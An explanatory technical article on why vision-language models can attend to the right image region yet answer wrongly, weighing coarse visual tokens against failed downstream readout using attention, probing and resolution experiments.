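# Why vision-language models look in the right place but answer wrong: perceptual resolution versus downstream readout

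## What are the two explanations for looking right and answering wrong?

A vision-language model, also called a multimodal large language model, takes an image and some text and answers in text. In most of these models, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model processes those vectors together with the words of a question. These models make many mistakes, sometimes even when their internal attention falls on the correct part of the image.

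In one example from *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) asked BLIP-2, an older vision-language model, about a word in a picture. The model answered "ama", but the right answer was "moma". Both end in "ma", which suggests that the model was probably using the right part of the picture.

The error has two possible explanations. On the resolution account, the vectors representing that part of the picture were too coarse to separate "moma" from "ama", so the language model had to answer without that detail. On the readout account, the vectors did separate the two words, but a later part of the model lost the difference or favored a more familiar string. Both accounts lead to the same output, but they call for different fixes. The first calls for finer visual input or a better encoder, and the second calls for a language model that makes better use of the vectors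 it already receives.

### From the picture to the answer

The model first fits the picture to a size its encoder accepts. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a model whose variants resize every image to a square of 224, 448 or 896 pixels a side, which gives 256, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens whatever the picture shows. Alibaba's Qwen series dropped the fixed size with Qwen2-VL, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) recounts, and since then larger images have produced more tokens.

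The vision encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector. Over many layers, it mixes information among all the patches, so each patch's final vector also reflects its surroundings.

The next component is the connector, a small network that maps the encoder's vectors into the space where the language model represents words. LLaVA-1.5, introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), has an encoder that works at 336 pixels a side and a two-layer connector that passes on one token per patch. Other connectors compress the encoder's output. BLIP-2's connector resamples it into a fixed number of tokens, so the missing "mo" could have disappeared there. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connector that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder features into a single token.

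The connector outputs a row of visual tokens, which enter the language model as part of one sequence, usually before the question. Each layer of the language model updates every vector in the sequence, so a visual token has a different state at each layer. The term "visual token" refers to all of these states. The last position in the sequence is the answer position. The model converts the final state there into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, picks one entry as the first piece of the answer, and repeats the process for the next piece.

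Qwen3-VL is a slightly more complicated case. It takes extra features from three depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the visual tokens' states in the first three layers of the language model, a technique called DeepStack. These features don't increase the resolution, because, as *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out, they sit on the same grid as the ordinary visual tokens and match them in number. The original DeepStack did increase it, by feeding in crops from an enlarged copy of the image.

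### Attention weight and transmitted content

The answer position gets visual information only through attention, either directly from the visual tokens or indirectly from the question tokens, which have already attended to the visual tokens.

Attention works as follows. Each layer contains a number of attention heads. In each head, a position produces a query vector, and every position it may attend to produces a key vector and a value vector. The head compares the query with the keys and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the result as a sum:

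output = α₁f(x₁) + α₂f(x₂) + α₃f(x₃) + …

Here α is the weight on a position, and f(x) is the vector that the position contributes, which is the position's value vector after one more linear step. An attention map, the heat map that researchers lay over an image to show where a model "looks", displays the α's but not f(x).

The omission matters in practice. Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT, an older text-only model, in which the marks that separate passages receive very large attention weights. The vectors behind those marks were short, so the marks contributed little to the output. For these marks, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, meaning that marks that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors.

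Length is only half of the problem, because a long vector can carry the wrong information. Suppose the answer position in the "moma" case puts most of its attention weight on the right tokens, but those tokens carry only something like "short word, ends in -ma". The attention map would look perfect, but the first two letters would still be missing.

In vision-language models, the content that attention heads read can change the answer even when attention weights do not explain the change. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed models a picture of, say, a blue strawberry and asked either what colour this strawberry is or what colour a strawberry usually is. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the heads that steer the answer shifted their attention between image and text when the question changed. In PaliGemma, the heads steered the answer through differences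 in the vectors they attended to.

Here, a model "looks in the right place", or has well-placed attention, when the answer position attends more to the evidence region than to comparable regions. The evidence region is the part of the image that contains the information needed to answer the question. Both explanations are compatible with well-placed attention. The vectors that attention delivers may lack the necessary detail, or later layers may fail to use detail that the vectors contain.

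### Why the question does not reach the visual tokens

These language models produce text from left to right, and a rule called causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model enforces the rule by adding minus infinity to the forbidden match scores, which makes their weights zero. The image usually comes before the question, so the visual tokens cannot attend to the question, although the question's words can attend to them. *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) treats this restriction as a defect of the standard design.

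*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) measured how the position of a question affects the way Qwen3-VL represents an image. It compared the visual tokens' states in a full prompt with their states when the model received the image alone, using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. When the question came after the image, the average similarity was 0.91. A question in that position cannot alter the visual tokens, and the small gap came from a system prompt placed before the image. Putting the question first did alter them, lowering the average to 0.86, and to 0.62 for the patches that changed most.

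When the image comes before the question, as it usually does, the visual tokens for a street scene are the same whether the question is about the lettering on a sign or the colour of the sky. They must already hold the answer to any question. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the values computed from the image as a stand-in for the image, since the model stores them once and all later text retrieves from the same store. This makes the dispute between the two accounts easier to define, because the tokens' contents do not depend on the wording of the question.

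PaliGemma is an exception because it drops the mask over the image and the prompt, so its visual tokens can depend on the question. This may partly explain why its steering shows up in the content of the vectors, though Lietzow and colleagues' comparison does not isolate this cause.

### What each account claims

Both accounts are claims about whether the visual tokens contain enough information to determine the right answer. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) expresses this with a hidden variable φ, which is 1 if the model's internal representations hold enough signal to support the correct answer for a given image and question, and 0 if they do not. The resolution account covers errors with φ = 0, and the readout account covers errors with φ = 1. The share of errors that are readout failures is P(φ = 1 | error). Nobody can observe φ directly, and most experiments in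 this field are attempts to find a good substitute for it.

"Resolution" is a slightly loose name for the first explanation, because visual tokens can lack detail for other reasons too. When detail is lost because the model shrinks the image or the connector merges tokens, more pixels or more tokens would help. But the encoder may also have learned to discard a distinction that is visible in the pixels, and a larger image may not restore it.

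In prior override, a well-known special case of the readout account, the model encodes what the image shows but answers from its language prior instead. A language prior is the answer that the model would favour from its text knowledge and the question alone, without the image. (*Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) uses the term more broadly, for a model's reliance on statistical patterns in text.) The usual example is a blue banana that a model calls yellow. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ask whether the model never encoded the blue or encoded it but still answered "yellow", and only the second is prior override. Readout can also fail when no prior is involved. For example, a model might encode the colours of two mugs but report the colour of the wrong one.

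A localization failure is a different problem, in which the answer position attends to the wrong part of the image and the contents of the right part have little effect on the answer. If BLIP-2 had read a different sign in the same picture, its answer would presumably have been the text of that sign. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) tests localization failure as a separate explanation for models that have to read text from images.

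Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from finding that models attend to the right region. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, take attention to the evidence region as a sign that the model has perceived the evidence, so they place the failure after perception. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern but concluded that the models locate small things well and perceive their details badly. Attention maps alone cannot settle this because they don't show what the attended tokens contain.

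Some errors fall outside these categories. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, describe a model that placed an insect's native range on the East Coast of North America. The model correctly said yes when asked whether the insect was a pale tussock moth, which is native to Europe and Asia. If such a model still gets the range wrong when the question names the moth, it may lack the fact, and changing how it handles images would not supply it.

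### When the evidence is present but weak

A yes-or-no φ is a simplification. Visual tokens can favour the right answer slightly, enough to count for something and too little to decide the matter. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) offers a model of how this might work. It takes two candidate answers and adds up the evidence for one over the other:

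score = β_V · e_V + β_T · e_T + π₀

Here e_V is the evidence from the image, e_T is the evidence from any accompanying passage, and π₀ is the prior preference. The β's are weights that differ between image and text. A positive score favours the first answer.

In a made-up example with no passage and an image weight of 1, the image favours the right answer by 1 (e_V = 1) and the prior favours the wrong one by 1.5, so the score is −0.5 and the model answers wrongly. A sharper image that raises e_V to 2 corrects the error. Rewording the question so that the prior shrinks from −1.5 to −0.5 also corrects it, without changing the image. The first change seems to support the resolution account and the second the readout account, even though both fix the same error.

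A single wrong answer may therefore have both causes, or neither. Vo and colleagues similarly warn that their error labels record how a model behaves under particular tests, and that an error may have no single identifiable source.

### What the accounts predict

Besides changing the image, researchers use three tools to look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states to test whether some information can be decoded from them. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which words score highest at that point. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied it to visual tokens. Activation patching replaces internal states in one run with states from another to test whether the answer changes.

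| Test | Resolution account | Readout account | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper image of the same scene | Answer becomes right, if coarseness caused the loss | Answer stays wrong | Answer may become right |
| Probe on the visual tokens | Right answer cannot be decoded | Right answer can be decoded | Right answer can be decoded, unreliably |
| Patch of visual-token states from a sharper image into the failed run | Answer becomes right | Answer stays wrong; a patch to later states can correct it | Score moves towards the right answer and may or may not tip it |

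In practice, these tests rarely separate the two explanations cleanly. Giving the model a sharper image is the easiest test to run, but a corrected answer does not prove that the detail was missing before, because stronger evidence can also override a prior that weaker evidence could not. Veikherman and colleagues note that a probe may succeed by picking up a spurious cue, or fail to extract a signal that is there.

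## Do models attend to the right place when they answer wrong, and what does that prove?

Some visual tokens attract heavy attention regardless of the question. Vision encoders seem to store information about the whole image in a few patches, and these patches are bright in a raw attention map even when they contain nothing relevant to the question. Showing that a model looks at the evidence therefore requires separating the attention caused by the question from attention that would be there anyway.

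### Relative attention and the attention ratio

Zhang and colleagues separate the two by running the model twice. They average the attention from the first answer position to each visual token over the heads of each layer. In models such as BLIP-2, whose connector resamples the image, a visual token has no fixed place in the image, so they also use the connector's attention to trace each token back to the patches. Then they run the same image with the instruction "Write a general description of the image", divide the first map by the second, patch by patch, and call the result relative attention.

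Next, they add up the relative attention inside the box around the evidence and divide it by the average for all boxes of that size in the same image:

attention ratio = relative attention in the evidence box ÷ average relative attention in boxes of equal size

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence box gets no more than an average box does. Here is a made-up example with only four patches, where the question is what a sign reads and the evidence box is one patch:

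| Patch | Attention under the question | Attention under the generic instruction | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.060 | 0.060 | 1.0 |
| Sign | 0.012 | 0.004 | 3.0 |
| Car | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.8 |
| Road | 0.006 | 0.005 | 1.2 |

The average relative attention is 1.5, so the sign's attention ratio is 3.0 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The sky's raw weight, however, is five times the sign's, and the same calculation on the raw weights gives the sign a ratio of 0.56, as if the model had mostly ignored it.

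The ratio depends only on how attention is spread within the image. If the model attended half as much to the whole image, every weight in the second column would halve and the ratio would still be 2. The ratio also guarantees fairly little about any one picture. By Markov's inequality, a ratio of 2 means at most half of the boxes of that size can score as high as the evidence box.

Zhang and colleagues applied this measure to TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. They marked the evidence by hand and kept the 4,370 question–image pairs in which the subject of the question appears only once. In all four models they tested (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5), the average ratio was clearly above 1 in most layers. It was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

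### Attention layer by layer

*Seeing but Not Believing*, by Liu and colleagues, found much the same thing in newer models. It used questions about scene text, documents, receipts and infographics from VisualCoT, a dataset in which people have drawn boxes around the evidence for each question. For each layer, Liu and colleagues compared the average attention per token inside the evidence region with the average outside it, without dividing by the attention under a generic instruction.

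In the example images, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the picture, layers 6 to 11 attended little to the image, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few patches, mostly in the evidence region. Across the dataset, deeper layers in LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models attended more to evidence tokens than to other tokens, even when the answer was wrong.

To find the layers that locate evidence best, they used a score called AUROC. Pick one patch inside the evidence region and one outside it at random. The AUROC is the chance that the inside patch gets more attention, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. They computed it on 100 TextVQA examples and kept the top tenth of layers in each model:

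| Model | Average over all layers | Average over the best layers | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 84.0% | 92.1% | 14, 15, 17, 19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.1% | 89.1% | 18, 22, 24 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 65.4% | 80.3% | 17, 19, 21, 23 |

These scores are high, but attention from the selected layers did worse on busier images. In the 7B LLaVA model, it scored 92.2% on the full TextVQA data and 77.9% on infographics.

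However, the AUROC figures mix right and wrong answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers about 86% of the TextVQA questions exactly right, so a sample of 100 would contain about 14 errors. An average of 89% could come from 92% on the right answers and 71% on the wrong ones. The only evidence specific to errors is the layer-by-layer comparison, which gives averages.

### One observation, two conclusions

The two groups reach opposite conclusions because they consider different pairs of explanations. Zhang and colleagues ask whether small text is hard to find or hard to make out. Attention to the right box seems to rule out trouble finding the text, which leaves trouble making it out, and they call this a perception limitation. Liu and colleagues ask whether a model fails to perceive the evidence or fails to use it, and they take attention to the evidence as ruling out a failure to perceive it.

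Both arguments work by elimination, and each one leaves out the other's conclusion. The first doesn't consider that a model might make out the text and lose it in a later layer. The second treats attending to something as perceiving it, so it doesn't consider that a model might attend to tokens that are too coarse. (Both papers also report that accuracy rises after a change to the image, cropping in one case and highlighting in the other, which is separate evidence.)

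Like BLIP-2's "ama", an example from Liu and colleagues fits either account. Given a picture containing the word "logitech", the model mentioned a "nano receiver" that the picture didn't support. They suggest that the two terms often appear together in training text and that the language prior overrode the image. But the tokens may have carried the brand name and only a blur for the rest of the label. The model would then have had only its prior to fill the gap, and it could have produced the same answer and attention map.

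Like any attention map, the attention ratio and the AUROC use only the attention weights, not the vectors those weights multiply. So neither would change if the sign's vector lost the detail needed to read the sign, or if a later layer failed to use that detail.

Well-placed attention is still weak evidence about how much detail a token holds. A head's weight on a token depends on the token's key, which the model computes from the token's state. If attention goes to the sign when the question is about the sign, the state probably holds enough information to mark that patch as a sign, or at least as text. But finding a sign takes less detail than reading it. So a defender of the resolution account has to accept that the tokens are good enough for finding things, but can easily do so.

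There is some evidence that models use partly separate components to find and identify objects. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited overlap between the attention heads that matter most for giving an object's location and those that matter most for classifying it. The separation isn't complete, since removing the classification heads also badly damaged localization.

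The attention results do count against localization failure as the usual cause of these errors. If models mostly went wrong by reading the wrong sign, their attention should have been much worse on wrong answers than on right ones. The same pattern appears outside text reading. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), for example, models attend to the right part of pictures altered to show three-legged animals but still miscount the legs.

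### How many individual errors have well-placed attention?

We can't answer this question from either set of curves, because an average can hide very different groups of errors. If 100 wrong answers have an average attention ratio of 2.1, all of them might have a ratio of 2.1, or 25 might have a ratio of 6 and the other 75 a ratio of 0.8. In the second case, three quarters of the errors involve less attention to the evidence than to an average box. The confidence bands that Zhang and colleagues draw around their curves show uncertainty about the average, not the spread of individual cases.

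The average ratio for a dataset is especially prone to being raised by a few extreme cases, because the ratio can't go below 0 but can go very high. LLaVA-1.5 divides the image into a grid of 24 × 24 patches, so a one-patch evidence box could in principle reach a ratio of 576.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan et al., 2026) examined a sample of 100 individual wrong answers by LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. In about 15% of them, attention was close to perfect, with a single tight cluster on the relevant object. In one case, the model was asked whether there was a chair, attended only to the chair, and answered "No".

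The 15% figure is a poor estimate of the share of errors with well-placed attention. The criterion is much stricter than requiring more attention to the evidence than to comparable regions, and far more errors could meet that looser standard. POPE also asks about absent objects, and a model that wrongly answers "Yes" to one of those questions has no correct object to attend to. With a sample of 100, the statistical uncertainty alone runs from about 9% to 23%.

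In the same work, Mann and colleagues tested whether the shape of the attention map predicts correctness. They measured the map's entropy, which is low when attention sits on a few patches, and counted its separate clusters. Over 3,090 answers from LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the cluster count, both indistinguishable from zero. Attention was scattered in about 22% of correct cases, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day.

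These measures capture how sharp attention is, and attention can be sharply focused on the wrong thing. In one example, PaliGemma attended tightly to a dog wearing a collar but answered "No" when asked whether the dog was wearing one. The evidence region is the collar or the dog's neck, which a tight cluster on the dog may not include. So the near-zero correlations are a good reason to distrust sharp-looking heat maps, but they don't show whether attention to the evidence predicts a right answer.

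A larger classifier given the full attention maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.725. Attention maps therefore contain some information about correctness that the simple summaries miss. Attention also matters to the computation. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 points in PaliGemma.

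An older comparison with people suggests that the weak link between looking and answering may not be inevitable. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tracked people's eyes while they answered questions about pictures, and measured how many standard deviations attention in the relevant boxes was above the image's average. On questions about an object's attributes, people who answered correctly scored 4.2 and people who answered wrongly scored 2.0, so looking in the wrong place was part of why people went wrong.

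The models of that time behaved differently. One model placed its attention best on these same attribute questions, scoring 3.2, but answered them worst. Chen and colleagues put this down to recognition weaker than people's. But on attribute questions, the correlation between attention and correctness depended on the model's design. It was about 0.33 in this model, which attended to whole detected objects, and about zero in models that attended to a grid of image regions.

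### Individual attention heads

Averaging over heads can hide a difference, just as averaging over questions can. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and one of them puts 60% of its visual attention on the evidence before a right answer and 40% before a wrong one. If the other heads don't change, the layer's average differs by 20 ÷ 32, or about 0.6 percentage points. On a chart of layer averages, the curves for right and wrong answers would nearly overlap.

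Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, looked for heads of this kind in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They ranked 128 heads by how strongly each attended to the evidence on a separate set of questions, whether or not the answers were right. On V*, a benchmark of small objects in high-resolution photographs, the top heads concentrated on the evidence far more often when the answer was correct. They also tested six models that answer without written reasoning. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models attended more to the evidence when they answered correctly than when they answered wrong.

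This weakens the claim that models attend to the evidence equally well whether they answer correctly or not. The correlation alone could arise because a large, clear object is probably easier both to find and to identify. But the heads also affect the answer. Switching off the top four lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. Training the top heads to attend more to the evidence raised accuracy by 1.8 points over otherwise identical training. So some errors seem to involve heads that attend poorly to the evidence, although the modest gain suggests that improving their attention, at least with this kind of training, fixes few of these errors.

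Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the bottleneck is "selection, not seeing". They base this mainly on an experiment in which the encoder processed the whole image but the language model received only the visual tokens inside the evidence box. Accuracy on the V* and TreeBench benchmarks was 60.7% with only those tokens, 60.1% with all the tokens, and 38.0% with an equal area of other tokens. The evidence tokens therefore carry most of what the model uses.

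The same numbers don't fit the conclusion well, though. If the main problem were picking out the evidence from thousands of other tokens, removing those tokens should have corrected many errors, but overall accuracy barely changed. Some questions may need context from outside the box, so gains and losses could have cancelled out. In artificial scenes with small objects, keeping only the evidence tokens raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, by 16.8 points. Still, close to 40% of the answers on V* and TreeBench were wrong even when the only visual tokens left were the evidence. Poor selection among visual tokens can't explain those errors, but missing detail or failed readout could.

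When a model reasons in writing, measuring attention only at the final answer can wrongly suggest that it never attended to the evidence. In Qwen3.5-4B, the selected heads strongly favoured the evidence at the points where the reasoning stated a visual fact, such as the colour of a kite. At the final answer, they attended no more to the evidence than to an equal area of background, because the answer followed from facts already written down.

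The position from which attention is measured matters in ordinary models too. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) measured attention from different positions in Qwen3-VL-8B and, for each, selected the 100 heads that attended most to a target region. Selections from two positions typically shared only 49 heads, whereas selections from two random halves of the same data shared at least 96. They then stopped the selected heads from attending to the image while the model chose which of four objects a photograph showed. Blocking heads selected by attention from the question's words hurt performance more than blocking random heads from the same layers, but they found no such difference for heads selected by attention from the last position of the prompt.

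The model begins its answer at that last position, and most of the attention maps in this debate come from there. If the result holds for other tasks, a map can highlight the right region even when the answer hardly depends on the attention it shows, and the visual information has already been passed to the question's words. However, naming the main object in a photograph is an easy task, and reading small text may work differently.

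Forcing attention onto a region tests more directly what information the model can get from the tokens there. *Gaze Heads* (2026) steered a selected group of attention heads towards one object in a photograph and asked the model what was there. The model named the object in 80.3% of cases when it was large and 76.2% when it was medium-sized. With a random group of other heads, the figures were between 18.6% and 36.6%. Kadir and Sonntag point out that this comparison used a single random group, and in their own steering test the selected heads did no better than random heads from the same layers.

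The steering in *Gaze Heads* worked less well on small objects. *Gaze Heads* attributes this to a small box covering only a handful of tokens, so that the model's natural attention outweighs the steering. But the model may also be unable to identify an object from so few tokens, however much attention they get.

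## How can visual tokens be too coarse to identify an object?

Detail can disappear in four ways before the language model receives any visual tokens. Shrinking the image may discard pixels. An object may cover so few patches that each vector must represent too much of it. The encoder may produce nearly the same vectors for two things that look different. The connector may compress away a difference that the encoder kept.

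### Counting the tokens on a small object

At 336 pixels a side, LLaVA-1.5's 14-pixel patches give 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. For an object that fills 0.5% of the image:

336 × 336 × 0.005 ≈ 564 pixels, or a square about 24 pixels wide

576 × 0.005 ≈ 2.9 tokens

Depending on where the grid falls, an object 24 pixels square touches four to nine patches and fills at most one. The others mix the object with its background.

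At 672 pixels a side, with the same patch size, the image becomes 2,304 tokens. The object is about 48 pixels wide and covers about 11.5 tokens. Doubling the object's width therefore requires four times as many tokens for the whole image.

Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, express this as the number of tokens that an object spans per side:

S = m · s / t

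Here, m is the object's width in the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks, and t is the width of a token in pixels. The object above has S ≈ 1.7 at 336 pixels and 3.4 at 672. If a model accepts at most N tokens for an image of W × H pixels, S can't exceed m√(N/WH), so doubling the token limit raises S by at most 41%. In one of the paper's examples, an architectural drawing 11,236 pixels wide has to fit into 2,500 tokens, which leaves its 74-pixel symbols 0.4 tokens wide.

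Different models fail at different values of S. When Shi, Gan and Jiang asked recent models to find every copy of a small target among look-alikes, the S at which a model found half of the copies ranged from below 0.3 to 1.28.

In principle, one token can store every pixel in its patch, since a patch of 14 × 14 pixels has 588 colour values and LLaVA's encoder represents it with 1,024 numbers. But the encoder's usual training doesn't require it to preserve those values. A low token count therefore makes missing detail likely but doesn't prove it.

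### Why attention can still find the object

Finding a sign in an image takes less detail than reading it. A model can find the sign if the sign's tokens differ from those of the rest of the image, but to read it, the model needs tokens that would be different if the sign had carried any other text.

The test images in *Know When to Zoom*, by Vohra and Xu (2026), show the gap between locating an object and identifying it. Each image has a random five-character code on a small label, surrounded by a thick red ring that stays visible however much the image shrinks. The ring marks the location, but the code could be any of 22⁵, or about 5.2 million, possibilities. None of the seven models read any code correctly when the text was less than half the size at which that model could read half the codes.

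In *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-grained MLLM Perception*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.5-4B tolerated roughly three to four times as much token compression when finding evidence in an image as when recognizing it, while keeping the same share of its answers correct. The model first drew a box around the evidence, then answered from a crop of that box. The researchers compressed the full scene to test finding and the crop to test recognition. They used only questions that the model answered correctly this way at full resolution and could not answer from the text alone.

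That ratio doesn't tell us how to convert between token counts on an object, because the crop started with at most 128 tokens and the scene had no such limit. A slightly inaccurate box can also still contain the evidence. But the result supports the idea that a model can attend to tokens that are too coarse to answer from.

Models can also fail to locate the evidence in a coarse image. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three models images with about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals and asked them to draw boxes around the evidence. The boxes covered the target for only 19% to 62% of the questions.

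### Pixels that the model never receives

An object that fills 0.5% of a 4,000 × 4,000 pixel photograph covers 80,000 pixels. After the model shrinks the photograph to 336 × 336 pixels, the object covers about 564, and no later layer can recover the lost detail from the smaller image.

Current commercial services have looser limits but still shrink large images. In Vohra and Xu's example, a car 20 pixels wide in a drone photograph of 8,000 × 6,000 pixels is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches Claude. They also compared Claude's current size limit with its older one. For an image that large, the current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side. If shrinking determines when text becomes too small to read, the smallest readable text should be 1.74 times as large under the older limit. It was 1.73 times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 times for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On images 4,096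 pixels wide, the ratio was only about 1.55, so shrinking explains less there.

This comparison can't separate the effect of fewer pixels from the effect of fewer tokens, because Claude's older limit reduces both. Gemini allows a better test because, at a given setting, it turns small and huge images into about the same number of tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash could read letters 0.15 tokens tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide, and letters just 0.06 tokens tall on one 8,000 pixels wide. Vohra and Xu infer that Gemini packs more pixels into each token when the image is large. The extra pixels evidently help, even though the letters span fewer tokens.

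### Too few tokens for the pixels that remain

In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) investigated why models do worse on small objects in ordinary benchmarks. The gap could have several causes. In TextVQA, the smallest fifth of the target texts cover only 26 to 80 pixels after the image shrinks to 224 pixels a side, less than half of one patch. But those images also contain about twice as many unrelated pieces of text as the images with the largest targets. To separate such factors, they printed random numbers on white backgrounds and varied one factor at a time, testing five open models of that period.

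One experiment varied only the detail by shrinking a picture of a number and then enlarging it to its original size. The number covered the same patches but looked blurrier. In all five models, scores rose as the effective font size went from 4 to 8, then levelled off. That is also about the point where people can start to read the digits.

One experiment varied size alone by enlarging text from font size 8 by up to 5.5 times, which adds no detail. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and Fuyu-8B read the enlarged text better, while LLaVA-1.5's performance changed less. Qwen-VL-Chat, which had trained on 25 million text-reading examples, was accurate even at the smallest size. The number of tokens a model needs therefore seems to depend partly on its training.

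Surprisingly, all the models except Fuyu-8B read a number better when a vertical patch boundary cut through it than when it sat whole inside one patch. A number that straddles two patches gets two vectors instead of one, which may help more than keeping it whole. Only LLaVA-1.5 clearly did better with horizontal boundaries, which cut every digit in half.

The effects of the other two factors are harder to attribute to coarse tokens. Placing as many as nine other numbers in the image lowered scores, although the target kept its size and sharpness. The target's position also mattered, with Qwen-VL-Chat scoring 58 points higher at the best position than at the worst. Some failures on small objects therefore happen even though the target gets as many pixels and tokens as before.

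Ge and colleagues have since extended the comparison between pixels and tokens to real photographs and newer models (Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3). They collected questions that a model answered wrongly from a shrunken image but correctly when also given a sharp crop of the right region. They then replaced the sharp crop with one cut from the shrunken image and enlarged by interpolation, which gave the model more tokens for the region but no new detail.

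The blurry enlargement had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original but still fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, depending on the model and benchmark. Enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. The extra tokens mattered more than isolating the region. Across two benchmarks, cropping the shrunken image without increasing its token density fixed 20% to 27% of the errors, while enlarging the crop fixed 65% to 74%.

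Text depended most on new pixels. When images were shrunk the most, Ge and colleagues classed 50% of the TextVQA errors as needing new pixels, compared with 23% on V*. These shares are upper bounds, because some of those errors disappeared when the blurry crop was enlarged further. About a third of the text errors still remained, which makes sense because blur can merge two letters into the same smudge.

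Enlarging a blurry crop adds no information, but it helps by removing a limit in the encoder. After enlargement, each vector represents a smaller part of the object, and the object's size is closer to those that probably dominated training.

Ge and colleagues also gave the language model only the original tokens from the right region. This fixed 13% to 25% of the errors, compared with 7% to 14% for tokens from a random region, so those tokens were rarely enough even without competition from the background. This result fits well with the resolution account, in which the original tokens lack the necessary detail. But the language model may also be bad at reading densely packed tokens that do contain the answer, and an experiment that measures only answers can't rule that out.

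### Visible differences that the encoder discards

An object's tokens can be uninformative even when the object is large and sharp. Many vision-language models took their encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match whole images with captions. A caption such as "a dog on a lawn" fits a dog facing left and a dog facing right equally well, so this training does little to make the encoder represent the direction.

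In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched for images that look different but that CLIP encodes almost alike. They compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, and kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, which they called "CLIP-blind pairs". They wrote 300 simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as which way a dog is facing, and gave a model credit only when it answered correctly for both images in a pair. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, while LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and the other open models scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

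They sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested encoders on 15 image pairs of each type. OpenAI's CLIP encoder solved 19.3% of the 135 pairs at 224 pixels and 20.0% at 336 pixels, a gain of one pair. SigLIP, a newer encoder, solved about 37%, but it didn't improve with resolution either.

These results are good evidence that resolution alone can't fix every coarse token, but weaker evidence that the detail is completely absent. The search compared one summary vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 patch vectors, where a small difference could survive. Even a similarity of 0.95 leaves some difference that a later layer could in principle amplify, and probes can test whether the detail is there. The selection also favours DINOv2, because it includes only pairs that DINOv2 separates and CLIP doesn't.

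Later work suggests that encoders can learn to keep more detail. Gou, Felemban and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Vision Language Models See Image Details?*, trained models to report the colour values of individual pixels. The models did poorly when only the connector and the language model were trained, and much better when the encoder was trained too. So the original features probably lacked those values or held them in a form that was hard to extract. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that further training of CLIP raises its score on the nine types of difference. Some of that gain may arise because Tong, Liu and colleagues chose image pairs on which CLIP failed, so almost any change to CLIP could raise its score.

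### Compression in the connector

The connector is the last place where detail can disappear before the language model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, compared what goes into the connector with what comes out in three models:

| Model | Into the connector (tokens × numbers per token) | Out of the connector | Total count of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 576 × 1,024 | 576 × 4,096 | 4 times as many |
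| Idefics2 | 576 × 1,152 | 64 × 4,096 | 60% fewer |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 576 × 1,280 | 144 × 3,584 | 30% fewer |

For the object that covered 2.9 patches, Qwen2.5-VL's merging leaves about 0.7 of a token.

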